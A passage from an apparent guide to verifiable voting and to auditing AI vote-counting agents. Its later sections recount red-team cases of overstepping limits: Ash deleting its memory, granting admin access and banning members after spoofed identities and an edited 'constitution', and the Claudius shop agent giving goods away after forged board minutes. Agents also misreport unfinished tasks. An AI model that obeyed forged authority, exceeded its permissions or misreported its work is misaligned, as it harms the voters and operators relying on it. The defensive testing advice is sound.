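| 559 to 441 | 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 5,200 to 4,800 | 201 | 0.003% | 1.5% |

In a company of 40, the organiser should therefore ask everyone to check.

The formula holds only if the attacker can't predict who will check. An operator who runs the lookup page can see who never visits it, and could alter those people's votes in the next poll. Publishing the whole list as one file hides which code a reader is looking for.

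A dishonest operator could also give the same code to two people who both voted for Tuesday. Both would check the same row and find it correct, so the operator could use the spare row for an invented vote. Letting each voter's device choose part of the code prevents this. The operator might instead add rows for people who never voted, so the organiser should publish the number of people who voted and let an independent observer compare it with the voter roll. Finally, the operator could show different lists to different people. Someone outside the organisation should keep a copy, so that voters can compare it with the one they see.

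A voter may also misremember their choice or lie about it. If the organiser's server digitally signs a receipt showing each voter's choice, a voter whose row is wrong can prove it.

### Why receipts make it easier to buy votes

A receipt that proves a choice to the voter also proves it to anyone else who sees it. A vote buyer can ask to see the code before paying, and a manager can ask employees for theirs at the next staff meeting. A voter could try to fool them by showing another person's code from the published list, but a buyer can prevent this by demanding the code right after the vote, before the list exists.

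Removing the codes doesn't fully solve the problem if the organiser publishes the voters' own words. A buyer could tell someone to write "Thursday, come rain or shine" and then search for that phrase. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trick with long paper ballots, where a voter fills in the less important contests in an unusual pattern agreed in advance.

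A list with receipts is good enough for choosing a meeting day, and a community that already votes by a public show of hands loses no secrecy by using one. But people need secrecy when they vote on redundancies or a manager's conduct. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) describes the central difficulty of elections as convincing the public that the result is correct while keeping each ballot secret.

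### How a public record can hold secret votes

A voting system is *end-to-end verifiable* if voters can check that it recorded their votes and anyone can check that it added the recorded votes correctly. Such systems publish the votes in encrypted form.

The organiser first needs a public record that people can add to but not change. One way to protect it is with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. In ElectionGuard, a free set of voting tools that Microsoft started developing in 2018, each voter receives a confirmation code, which is a hash of their encrypted ballot. The code can also depend on the previous ballot's code. If someone then alters the 100th of 1,000 ballots on a device, its code and the codes of all later ballots change, so any of 901 voters could notice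 instead of just one.

The record can be published on an ordinary web page instead of a blockchain. Benaloh and colleagues say that most verifiable elections have done this, and that an open blockchain may cause more problems than it solves when one known authority publishes the record. They suggest inviting candidates to keep their own copies.

Before sending a vote, the voter's device encrypts it with a *public key*, a number that everyone knows. Decrypting the vote requires the matching *private key*. The device also mixes a new random number into each vote. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) explains that without this random number, an attacker could encrypt every option with the public key and see which result matched a voter's encrypted ballot.

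Encryption gives voters a new way to inflate their submissions. If the system adds up numbers that nobody can read, a voter could encrypt 41 instead of 1. Each ballot therefore comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the encrypted number is either 0 or 1 without revealing anything else about it.

The proof works like a test with two questions, one that the device can answer if the vote is 0 and another that it can answer if the vote is 1. The device can fake an answer only if it picks the question itself. Each question is a number, and the two must add up to a hash of the encrypted vote and of values the device has already fixed. The device can therefore choose one question freely, but the hash then determines the other. If the vote is 0 or 1, the device gives a real answer for that value and fakes the other, and an observer can't tell which is fake. A device that encrypted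 41 would have to fake both answers, which it can't do because it can choose only one of the questions.

### Adding three votes without decrypting them

The organiser now has to find the total without decrypting anyone's vote. Helios, Belenios and ElectionGuard, three systems compared below, can all do this with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets people do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A small example shows how. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The private key is 3 and the public key is 2³ = 8. To encrypt a vote v, the device picks a random number r and computes two numbers:

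first part = 2ʳ

second part = 2ᵛ × 8ʳ

Three people vote on a proposal, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no.

| Vote | Random number | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| All three multiplied | | 2 | 9 |

The public record contains only the last two columns. The two yes votes look different there because each was encrypted with a different random number. Anyone can multiply together the numbers in each column. The first parts give 4 × 16 × 18 = 1,152, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23, and the second parts give 13 × 2 × 3 = 78, which leaves 9.

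Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the pair (2, 9) encrypts the sum of the votes. To decrypt it, the holder of the private key raises 2 to the power 3, which gives 8, and then divides 9 by 8. Division here means finding the number whose product with 8 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. That number is 4, since 8 × 4 = 32, which is 23 + 9. Because 4 is 2², the total is two yes votes.

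ElectionGuard uses the same idea with numbers more than 1,200 digits long and a slightly different formula for the second part. Finding the exponent at the end is still quick because the total can't exceed the number of votes cast.

Adding works less well when voters rank the options, because the count may eliminate options over several rounds. A *mixnet* handles such votes by shuffling them before decryption. Each of several servers takes the encrypted ballots, changes their appearance with new random numbers, and outputs them in a different order. It also proves that it has not added, removed or changed any votes. As long as one server keeps its order secret, nobody can connect the decrypted votes to the voters. The decrypted rankings are still visible, so with many options a vote buyer could again ask for an unusual ranking.

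Benaloh and colleagues consider mixnets more cumbersome than addition, which they chose for ElectionGuard. They found that election officials were reassured by a promise that nobody would ever decrypt an individual cast ballot.

### Dividing the key among trustees

Anyone who holds the whole private key can decrypt every vote. End-to-end verifiable systems therefore divide the key among several *trustees*, a minimum number of whom must work together to decrypt.

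The key of 3 from the example can be split among three trustees using the line y = 3 + 2x. The trustees receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 5, 7 and 9. Any two trustees can combine their points to find where the line crosses x = 0, which is the key. One trustee alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross x = 0 at any height. Requiring three trustees takes a parabola instead of a line, and each further trustee required raises the degree of the curve by one. Real systems also do this arithmetic with remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

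In ElectionGuard, the trustees, called guardians, create the decryption key together. Each guardian picks a secret number, encodes it in a curve, and sends each of the other guardians a different point on that curve. The key is the sum of all the secret numbers, and no computer ever holds it. After the vote, each guardian uses their own share of the key to partly decrypt the encrypted total, and software combines the results.

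The trustees also have to prove that they decrypted the total honestly. In *SmartphoneDemocracy* (2025), a design for voting by phone, each trustee publishes a partial decryption with its own proof, and anyone can check the proofs and combine the decryptions. ElectionGuard merges the proofs into one, so that people who write verification software don't have to account for absent trustees.

Trustees protect the secrecy of the votes. If enough of them conspire, they can read individual ballots, but others can still check the total. Benaloh and colleagues point out that even all the trustees and the administrator together couldn't fake the evidence for a false total.

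### Testing the device that encrypts the vote

A rigged device could encrypt "Thursday" when the voter pressed "Tuesday". The voter couldn't see the difference, and the confirmation code would match the wrong ballot.

ElectionGuard and Helios let voters challenge the device that encrypts their ballots. The device first encrypts the ballot and displays a confirmation code, which commits it to that encrypted version. The voter then either casts the ballot or asks the device to open it. If asked, the device reveals the random numbers it used for the encryption, and the voter can use other software to check whether the ballot contained the right choice. An opened ballot is no longer secret, so the voter discards it and starts again.

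A cheating device has to commit to a ballot before the voter decides whether to challenge it. If voters challenge 5% of ballots at random and the device falsifies 60, it has about a 5% chance of escaping detection. This protection disappears if the device can predict which ballots will be challenged. Benaloh and colleagues report that some ElectionGuard users wanted voters to announce their challenges in advance, or wanted to remove the challenge altogether.

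The challenge is also hard to use. In *Features and usage of Belenios in 2022*, Cortier, Gaudry and Glondu (2022) left it out of their system, Belenios, citing studies that found it very hard to get right and able to reveal the vote if people use it badly. For a newer version, Cortier, Gaudry and colleagues (2024), in *Belenios with Cast-as-Intended*, instead used a check on whether two symbols are the same, and tested the design on 165 people at a research centre.

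### Comparing four systems

Helios, created by the software engineer Ben Adida, runs online votes in a web browser. A French research group based Belenios on it. ElectionGuard is mainly for polling stations, where it runs beside the existing count. MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) runs votes on the Ethereum blockchain and is designed to make buying votes difficult.

| System | What others can verify | Whom voters still have to trust | Where people have used it |
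|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | The recorded ballots add up to the result, and a device encrypts choices correctly | The server not to add ballots; the trustees and the voter's device for secrecy | Elections of the cryptologists' association described below |
| Belenios | The total, and that the ballots came from people with valid credentials | The server and the credential issuer not to collude; the voter's device; the trustees for secrecy | About 7,000 elections by October 2024 |
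| ElectionGuard | The total, and that a device encrypts choices correctly | Whoever checks eligibility; the guardians and the voting device for secrecy | Public elections in five US states, party caucuses in Congress, and a French suburb |
| MACI | The coordinator processed the recorded messages by the rules and counted them correctly | The coordinator for secrecy; whoever decides who may register | Mostly votes on grants in Ethereum communities |

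Belenios was designed to stop a dishonest server from casting votes for people who stayed away, which is possible in Helios. In Belenios, a separate *credential authority* sends each voter a secret code, which the voter's device uses to sign the ballot. The voter also needs a password from the server, so neither the server nor the authority alone can cast an absent person's vote. Cortier and colleagues report that their public platform ran more than 1,400 elections in each of 2020 and 2021, mostly for academics and associations, though a German political party and some EU institutions also used it.

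The shift-pattern vote described earlier already involves the parties that Belenios needs. The company could run the server, and the outside firm that issues the codes could act as the credential authority. Management, the staff representatives and the firm could each hold a share of the decryption key.

Outsiders can monitor a Belenios election while it is running. According to instructions published by LIMOS, an auditor checks, among other things, that no ballot disappears unless the same voter has replaced it, and that nobody has changed the program in the voter's browser. The server supplies that program, so a corrupt server could otherwise send one that leaks or changes votes. *Belenios* (Bossuat, Brocas and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation of the system by Quarkslab, a security company, under a French government certification scheme.

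ElectionGuard's website offers six independent programs for checking its records. Voters who suspect the organiser should use one of these instead of the organiser's software. Haines, Gore and Stodart (2020), in *Machine-checking the universal verifiability of ElectionGuard*, used a computer to check a proof that the published records provide the promised evidence. ElectionGuard has remained little used in public elections, and Dark Reading's *Open Source Tool Allows Voters to Verify Election Results* reported that officials would not use it in the 2024 presidential election. Benaloh and colleagues do not recommend it for public elections over the internet.

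In MACI, voters send encrypted, signed messages to a public blockchain, and one coordinator decrypts and counts them. A voter can secretly replace their signing key at any time, then send a vote with the old key while a vote buyer watches. The count ignores that vote, but the buyer sees only the encrypted message and can't tell whether it counted. The coordinator publishes a zero-knowledge proof of the total, so it can't falsify the count or skip a recorded message. However, it sees every vote and could tell the buyer which voters used an old key.

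The other three systems do not prevent a vote buyer from watching someone vote at home. Belenios lets people vote again later, but this helps only if the buyer doesn't keep the voter's codes.

### The cryptologists who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, used Helios in 2025 to elect three directors and four officers. It scheduled voting from 13 October to 14 November (IACR, 2025). Three members of the election committee each held part of the private key, and decrypting the result required all three parts.

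One of the election's trustees, Moti Yung, lost his private key. In a statement reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the International Association for Cryptologic Research called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was technically impossible to obtain the result. The encrypted votes were intact and anyone could still have added them up, but nobody could decrypt the sum.

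The association had to hold the election again. NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election* reports that the new vote was set for 21 November to 20 December, with the same voters and candidates. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him. This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. heise online's *WTF* reports that the association also promised a clear procedure for looking after the keys.

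According to the statement, the original rule was meant to stop two trustees from colluding "to determine the outcome". Here "determine" must mean "find out", since trustees can't change the outcome without leaving invalid proofs. The rule therefore protected the association well against an early leak, but at the risk of losing the whole election.

Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their share, independently of the others. With three trustees, the chance of losing the result is 5.9% if all three shares are needed. If any two are enough, the chance falls to 0.12%, but two dishonest trustees can read the votes. With five trustees and a minimum of three shares, the chance is below 0.01%, and reading the votes still takes three people. An organiser who can find five reliable trustees should prefer this arrangement. The trustees should also practise by decrypting a test vote before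 the real one opens, and store a backup of each share separately.

### What a valid proof does not cover

These systems prove that the organiser added the recorded votes correctly, but not that every voter is real. If the voter roll includes 12 invented people and someone votes for them, their ballots will have valid credentials and proofs. Benaloh and colleagues leave eligibility outside ElectionGuard for this reason. In US public elections, the names of those who voted are public, so observers can compare the number of names with the number of ballots and look for fictitious names. Benaloh and colleagues note that if the list is secret, outsiders can hardly tell whether insiders added votes. An open web poll has no such list, and encrypting its votes would not stop sybils.

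The proofs also don't show that a model read written votes correctly. If a model misread the votes and software encrypted the wrong choices, every proof would still be valid and anyone could verify the wrong result. The voter therefore has to see and accept the choice before the device encrypts it.

Written votes also weaken secrecy. A vote is secret only if the voter's own device encrypts it, but a model on the organiser's server has to read the message unencrypted, so the organiser could see everyone's choice even if the software encrypts it later. People who need a secret ballot should vote by pressing a button on their own device, or use a model that runs there.

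### Showing which model read the votes

An organiser may claim to have used a particular model with published instructions, but voters may suspect that the organiser used a different model or edited the answers. There are two ways to supply evidence for the claim.

*Hardware attestation* uses a processor that can run a program in a protected area of memory. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs and includes them in the signed statement, an observer can check that this model, with these instructions, gave these answers to these messages. Some processors and graphics chips already support this, and it usually slows the model only moderately. Much of the work is writing software that others can inspect and rebuild to get the same hash.

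Observers who rely on attestation have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the organiser may have physical control of the machine. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. Someone with such a key can sign false attestations. Attestation is therefore more convincing from a cloud provider's computer than from a server in the organiser's office.

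A *proof of model computation* lets others verify a model's answer without trusting the chip it ran on. The operator publishes a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and produces a zero-knowledge proof that running the model on a given message led to a given answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than reading the vote did, and for a large model it can take minutes per answer. For a thousand short votes, it would usually be more practical to have a person read them.

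If the model is public and the messages aren't confidential, observers can run the model on the messages again. They should expect a few answers to differ from the originals, because small differences between machines can change a model's output even with the same settings.

All three methods show only that the model produced an answer. If it misclassified a sarcastic vote or followed an instruction hidden in a message, the attestation or proof would still be valid. The operator could also drop messages before the model received them, so voters need a receipt for each message and a way to check that the message was among the inputs.

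### Rereading a random sample by hand

The most direct way to check whether a model read the votes correctly is to have people read some of them too. Election officials use a similar method, the *risk-limiting audit*, which has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong result. In the most efficient kind, as Benaloh and colleagues describe it, officials publish a record of each ballot with an identifier, then compare randomly chosen paper ballots with their records.

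To check a vote counter, the auditor compares a sample of the ledger's rows with the original messages. The sample has to be large enough to be likely to include at least one wrong row if enough rows are wrong to have changed the winner. The following sample sizes give a 95% chance of this.

| Recorded result | Misread votes that could have changed the winner | Messages to reread |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 19 | 2 | 31 |
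| 505 to 495 | 6 | 393 |
| 520 to 480 | 21 | 132 |
| 600 to 400 | 101 | 28 |
| 5,200 to 4,800 | 201 | 147 |

In large votes, the sample size depends mostly on the lead in percentage points. With a lead of four points, a sample of 132 messages is enough for 1,000 votes, and 147 is enough for 10,000. Dividing 6 by the lead as a share of the votes gives a rough estimate, here 6 ÷ 0.04 = 150. In small votes, it is simpler to reread every message.

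How the auditor draws the sample matters as much as its size:

1. The organiser publishes a hash of the ledger, which prevents anyone from correcting rows later without detection.
2. Someone then picks the rows by a public random method, such as rolling dice in front of both sides.
3. The auditor gets the original messages from the mail server or chat service, because an operator who altered a choice could also have altered the text in the ledger.
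4. The reader decides what each message means before seeing the recorded choice.
5. The auditor also picks some messages directly from the server and looks for them in the ledger, since a vote that the operator dropped has no row to sample.

If the sample contains no errors, the organiser can confirm the result. An error means that the auditor has to read more votes, though it does not show that the wrong side won. The test therefore suits votes where most people pressed a button or replied with a number. It is less useful when a model has interpreted a thousand free-text votes and the result is close. If the model misread 31 of 1,000 votes, as in an earlier example, a sample of 132 would contain about four errors and would not settle the result. At ten seconds per message, one person could reread all 1,000 in under three hours.

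An audit can also preserve secrecy. Benaloh and colleagues describe a method in which officials encrypt and publish every ballot, prove that the ballots match the announced total, and decrypt only those in the sample. A voter who sold their vote and agreed to mark the ballot in a recognisable pattern can say that it wasn't in the sample, so the buyer can't be sure whether the voter complied. In a workplace, it may be enough for one auditor trusted by both sides to read the sampled messages in private.

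A hand recount is enough when voters accept the voter roll and believe that the original messages are intact. It needs no special software, and people can understand it without mathematics. If voters suspect the organiser of changing messages on the server, an auditor can ask a sample of voters to compare the server's copy of their message with the one in their sent mail.

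## Testing the agent and handling a disputed result

A rehearsal before the vote can find many of the mistakes that an audit would find only afterwards, so the organiser can fix them before anyone loses a vote.

### A rehearsal with planted fakes

Before an election, US officials test their counting machines with ballots whose contents they know. Under rules published by the Iowa Legislature (2025), officials first print a report showing that the scanner holds no votes. They then feed in ballots marked according to a written plan and compare the totals with the plan. If the totals differ, they correct the error and repeat the test, and they may not use a machine that never passes. Each candidate gets a different number of test votes, because with equal numbers a scanner that swapped two candidates would still produce the expected totals.

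An AI vote counter needs this test and some deliberate attacks as well. The organiser writes a batch of submissions, notes the correct outcome of each, and sends them through the channel that voters will use. For a vote among about 1,200 people, the batch might look like this:

| Test submissions | Number | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from invented staff, former staff and addresses one letter away from a real one | 100 | No new vote in the total |
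| Groups of repeated votes, each group from one person | 30 | One vote per person |
| Claims to vote for a whole team | 30 | One vote, for the sender |
| Messages posing as the organiser, the board or technical support | 60 | The same rules as before, and an alert to a person |
| Votes that contain instructions to the model | 300 | The sender's real choice, and no effect on other votes |
| Honest votes, including sarcasm, spelling mistakes and changes of mind | 300 | The choice the voter meant |

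The honest votes matter as much as the attacks, because an agent that rejected everything would do well on most of the other rows. The organiser should record the fakes the agent accepts and the honest votes it rejects or misreads. Counting the errors on honest votes separately for each option shows whether they favour one side.

Testers should check the ledger instead of asking the agent how it did. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break six AI agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the files on its computer showed otherwise.

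The same experiment is a good reason to repeat each attack in a new conversation, even if the agent resists the first attempt. One researcher changed his display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash compared the account numbers and refused to obey. The researcher then used the same false name in a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier exchange. This time Ash deleted the files that held its memory and gave him administrative access.

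The test submissions should look like real ones, so the word "test" should not appear anywhere the model can read it. The organiser can track them in a separate list of message numbers. Some testers should be outsiders. Anthropic found that its staff attacked Claudius, the AI that ran a shop in its office, less once the shop seemed normal to them, which was one reason it invited the Wall Street Journal to try.

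After the test, the organiser should change nothing. A new model version or a reworded instruction means running the test again.

### What the test results mean

Suppose none of the 300 votes with hidden instructions fools the agent. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, all 300 trials would succeed only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the organiser can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut for tests without failures is

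highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

For the 60 messages with forged authority, this gives 5%.

The shortcut works only if the trials are independent. Sending the same text 300 times reveals a lot about how the agent handles that text, but almost nothing about how it handles others. Thirty different texts sent ten times each are closer to 30 trials than to 300, which raises the limit to about 10%.

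The result also applies only to attacks like those in the batch. As described earlier, filters that seemed almost perfect against prepared attacks failed when attackers adapted their texts to them. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the agent can resist a skilled attacker, and it cannot replace a design in which one message can affect only one vote.

Now suppose the agent accepts 8 of the 100 votes from false identities. The best estimate of the acceptance rate is 8%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%. The acceptance rate is the "share of identities accepted" in the attack-cost formula. An attacker who needs 41 false votes would have to make about 510 attempts at a rate of 8% but only about 270 at 15%, so the organiser should plan for 270.

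It also helps to look at which eight fakes the agent accepted. If all of them used former employees' accounts, the organiser can close those accounts and test again with new fakes. Reusing the old ones would show only that the agent now rejects those eight.

Stricter checks usually reject more honest votes. Suppose a stricter setting halves the acceptance of fakes from 8% to 4%, but raises the rejection of honest votes from 2% to 6%. In a vote with 1,200 honest submissions and 100 fakes, it stops four more fakes and rejects 48 more genuine voters. Those voters will probably be spread across both sides, so the margin may not change much, but they have still lost their votes. A better option is to send suspicious submissions to a person for review and reject few outright.

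Steps that depend on a model need large test samples. Where ordinary code makes the decision, a few tests of each route into the system are enough, including one with two votes sent at the same instant, because a program that rejects a used voting code will reject it every time.

### Removing the test votes

In June 2021, New York City held its first mayoral primary with ranked-choice voting and published a count that included test ballots. CBS News' *Confusion reigns after New York City tries to release first ranked-choice tally* (2021) reports that the count showed about 940,000 in-person votes, up from 800,000 on election night. The earlier figure supposedly covered 96% of the in-person votes, so the total should have been about 833,000. Eric Adams, the leading candidate, publicly questioned the increase. The city's Board of Elections then found that its staff had not cleared the test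 ballots from the system, and it withdrew the results. The NYC Campaign Finance Board puts the number of test votes at more than 135,000.

Nobody had attacked the count, and comparing two totals before publication would have caught the mistake. An organiser with a voter roll has a better check, because the number of counted votes must equal the number of used voting codes.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2022), a guide for election officials, recommends labelling test ballots, sealing them away and making sure that later counts exclude them. It also recommends publishing the test results. For an AI vote counter, the simplest method is to run the test with the same software but a separate, temporary ledger and a separate set of voting codes:

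1. Cancel all the test codes.
2. Save the test ledger and its log where the counting software cannot read them.
3. Clear the agent's notes and conversation history, which may still contain test votes or hostile text.
4. Connect the empty ledger that will hold the real votes, run the counting query, and have a second person confirm that every total is zero.
5. Send one of the cancelled codes and check that the software refuses it.

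The organiser should keep the test records. If someone later disputes the result, the records show which version of the system passed and what it got wrong.

### Who may change the rules of an open vote

Anthropic gave Wall Street Journal reporters control of the shop agent to test both the original setup and the later one with an AI chief executive. Anthropic says the reporters found creative ways to get free stuff. The newspaper reported in December 2025 that one of these was a set of forged company documents, including minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the chief executive's authority and stopped the shop from selling for profit. The agents eventually accepted the documents, and the goods became free.

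A model better at spotting forgeries would have helped, but the more basic fault was that a document sent by a customer could change the shop's rules. Even a person may be unable to tell real minutes from a careful fake, though they can phone a board member on a known number to check. The organiser can also make sure that nothing sent through the voting channel changes a rule. If the board does extend a deadline, it tells the organiser, who makes the change from a separate account.

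An attacker can also change the rules an agent follows without sending a message that looks like an order. In another part of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the page. The researcher later added a list of banned members with invented reasons and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team. It also passed the link to other agents without being asked.

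Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often agents fail. Ash ran on one model, Kimi K2.5, and could rewrite its own instructions, which an organiser should never allow. Even so, an agent that counts votes should read the rules from a copy that neither it nor the voters can edit. Keeping the list of eligible voters in a shared document would be as dangerous as Ash's constitution.

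The question, options, voter roll, deadline and counting rule should therefore stay fixed once voting opens. The organiser can publish a few exceptions beforehand, such as extending the deadline by two hours if the voting form is down for two hours. Some mistakes, such as leaving an option off the form, can't be fixed this way. The organiser should then close the vote and start again, because people have already voted without seeing every option.

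### What the agent may do alone

| Action | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Record a submission and suggest how to read it | Agent |
| Flag a suspicious vote and give the reason | Agent |
| Report a total that code has calculated | Agent |
| Change the question, options, deadline or counting rule | Authorised person |
| Add or exclude a voter | Authorised person |
| Declare a binding result, or cancel the vote | Authorised person |
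| Carry out the decision | Authorised person |

The software has to enforce these limits, because a persuasive message may lead the agent to ignore an instruction not to exclude voters. The agent's account should have no permission to edit the roll or the rules, and an authorised person should approve changes through their own login, not by replying to the agent in the chat.

The AI agent Claudius acted on an unverified report of theft. An employee said that people were taking items without paying, and Claudius proposed messaging the thieves, whose names it did not know. It also offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone. If a voter reports cheating, an agent that counts votes should instead add the report to a list for a person to investigate.

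These limits move the power to manipulate the vote from the agent to the authorised person. A manager who dislikes the likely result could exclude some voters or find a reason to extend the deadline, and has a clearer motive to do so than a language model does. The organiser can make this power harder to abuse by publishing the grounds for exclusion in advance and recording every decision in a log that the manager cannot edit.

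Requiring two people for any intervention also helps. The Council of Europe's *Rec(2004)11* (2004), a set of standards for electronic voting, required at least two people to carry out any intervention while voting was open, with observers and a written report. According to *Updated European Standards for E-voting* (2017), the Council has since replaced these with 49 new standards that also cover systems that only count votes. In a workplace, the two people could be a manager and a staff representative.

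Officials who review flagged votes should decide whether to exclude each one without seeing which option it supports. The log should include the flags they dismiss as well as the votes they exclude, because a dishonest official can help one side by leaving its false votes in the count. After voting closes, the organiser can publish how many votes the officials excluded for each option and why.

Two people can still conspire to cheat, and a log helps only if someone reads it. But the voters know who these two people are and can challenge their decisions. If the agent holds the same powers, anyone who can send it a convincing message may be able to use them.

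### When the lead is large enough

Some doubts will remain after the count. A *doubtful vote* here is either a counted vote that may not belong to an eligible voter or an uncounted vote that may be valid. Removing the first kind or adding the second changes the lead by at most one. A misread vote, as shown earlier, can change it by two. The organiser should declare a winner only if

doubtful votes + 2 × possible misread votes < lead

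If the two sides are equal, the true result could be a tie.

Suppose option A leads option B by 612 votes to 571, and 18 votes are doubtful. The doubtful votes could reduce A's lead from 41 to 23. Each misread vote could reduce it by 2 more, so A would still be ahead with up to 11 misread votes. The organiser has someone reread 300 randomly chosen votes, and they find no errors. The organiser can then be 95% confident that no more than 10 of the 1,183 votes are misread. Together, the doubtful and misread votes would reduce the lead by at most 18 + 20 = 38, so A has won.

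With 60 doubtful votes, the organiser cannot declare a winner, even if the agent read every vote correctly. If all 60 were false votes for A, B would have won by 19.

The rule assumes the worst about every doubt, but the organiser can sometimes relax it by checking which option the doubtful votes were for. Suppose all 60 are already in the count, 33 of them for A and 27 for B. The worst case for A is that only its 33 are removed, and it would still lead by 579 to 571. A has therefore won if no more than three votes are misread. To be 95% confident of that, the organiser needs someone to reread about 625 of the 1,183 votes, just over half, and find no errors. The list of doubtful votes has to be final before anyone looks at the choices. Otherwise, someone who wants A to win could mark only B's votes as doubtful.

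### Contact, recount, rerun or leave it open

| Remedy | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the doubtful voters | Whether they are eligible and cast the vote | The votes of people who do not reply |
| Recount from the original messages | Misread, missing and duplicate votes | Whether the voters are real |
| Run the vote again | Faults that affected too many votes to separate | What people would have chosen the first time |
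| Report the result as inconclusive | Nothing, but it avoids a false claim | Which side won |

Contacting voters is usually the best first step when identity is in doubt. Suppose the organiser reaches 45 of the 60 doubtful voters. Thirty-five confirm their votes and ten say they never voted. Seven of those ten votes were for A and three for B, so removing them leaves A ahead by 605 to 568, a lead of 37. The 15 votes still in doubt could reduce that lead by at most 15, and the ten possibly misread votes could reduce it by another 20. That makes 35 in total, so A has won and no one has to vote again.

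A recount would not have helped here, because a false vote looks the same the second time. Recounting is the right remedy when people doubt the model's reading or the counting code. New York could also keep its real ballots and count them again, because the board knew which records were tests.

A new vote is fairer when the organiser cannot separate good votes from bad, for example because someone copied the whole list of voting codes. But people already know the first result and may change their vote or not bother to take part, and whoever lost gets a second chance. If the organiser doesn't fix the original weakness, the new vote can be manipulated in the same way.

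An advisory poll does not need a winner. With 60 unresolved votes, the organiser can report that A led by 41 but that the true result could be anywhere from A leading by 101 to B leading by 19. A binding vote needs a fallback, which the organiser should announce before voting opens. The usual fallback is to keep the current arrangement until a new vote produces a clear result.

### Attacks meant to void the vote

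Someone who expects to lose may be content to have the vote cancelled, especially if that keeps the current arrangement in place. Clumsy fake votes may work better for this person than convincing ones, because the aim is for people to notice them and lose confidence in the count.

The rule above would make this easier if the organiser only compared the number of doubtful votes with the lead. Suppose A honestly beats B by 612 to 571, and an attacker adds 21 obvious fake votes for B. A's recorded lead falls to 20, which is less than the 21 doubtful votes, so the organiser would refuse to declare a winner. But A wins either way, by 20 votes if the fakes are counted and by 41 if they are removed. The organiser should therefore check which candidate received the doubtful votes before withholding a result. An attacker would then need 41 such votes to cast doubt on A's win.

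A voter roll offers much more protection. Emailed votes from people who are not on the roll are rejected rather than marked doubtful, so even ten thousand of them would not enter the calculation. To create 41 doubtful votes, the attacker would have to steal voting codes or persuade real voters to deny having cast their votes. An open web poll has no such barrier, which is another reason not to use one for a binding decision.

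The organiser should also define in advance what makes a vote doubtful. A vote could count as doubtful if the owner of the voting code denies casting it, but a losing candidate's complaint that "many votes look strange" would not be enough. The organiser should not discard a whole group of similar votes just because some are fake, since an attacker could send crude fakes in support of the other side to get that side's genuine votes thrown out too.

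If a new vote is needed, the organiser should hold it soon, on a date set by the published rules, with a stronger identity check. Otherwise the attacker can use the same method again and keep the current arrangement in place indefinitely.

The agent must not have the power to cancel the vote, because an angry voter may talk it into doing so. Ash, an AI agent, had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them used this legitimate complaint to demand larger and larger concessions. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its saved memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. It changed course only when its owner told it to stay. A voter with a genuine privacy complaint could pressure a counting agent in the same way to delete votes or stop the count. The agent should acknowledge the complaint, pass it to a person and keep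 counting.
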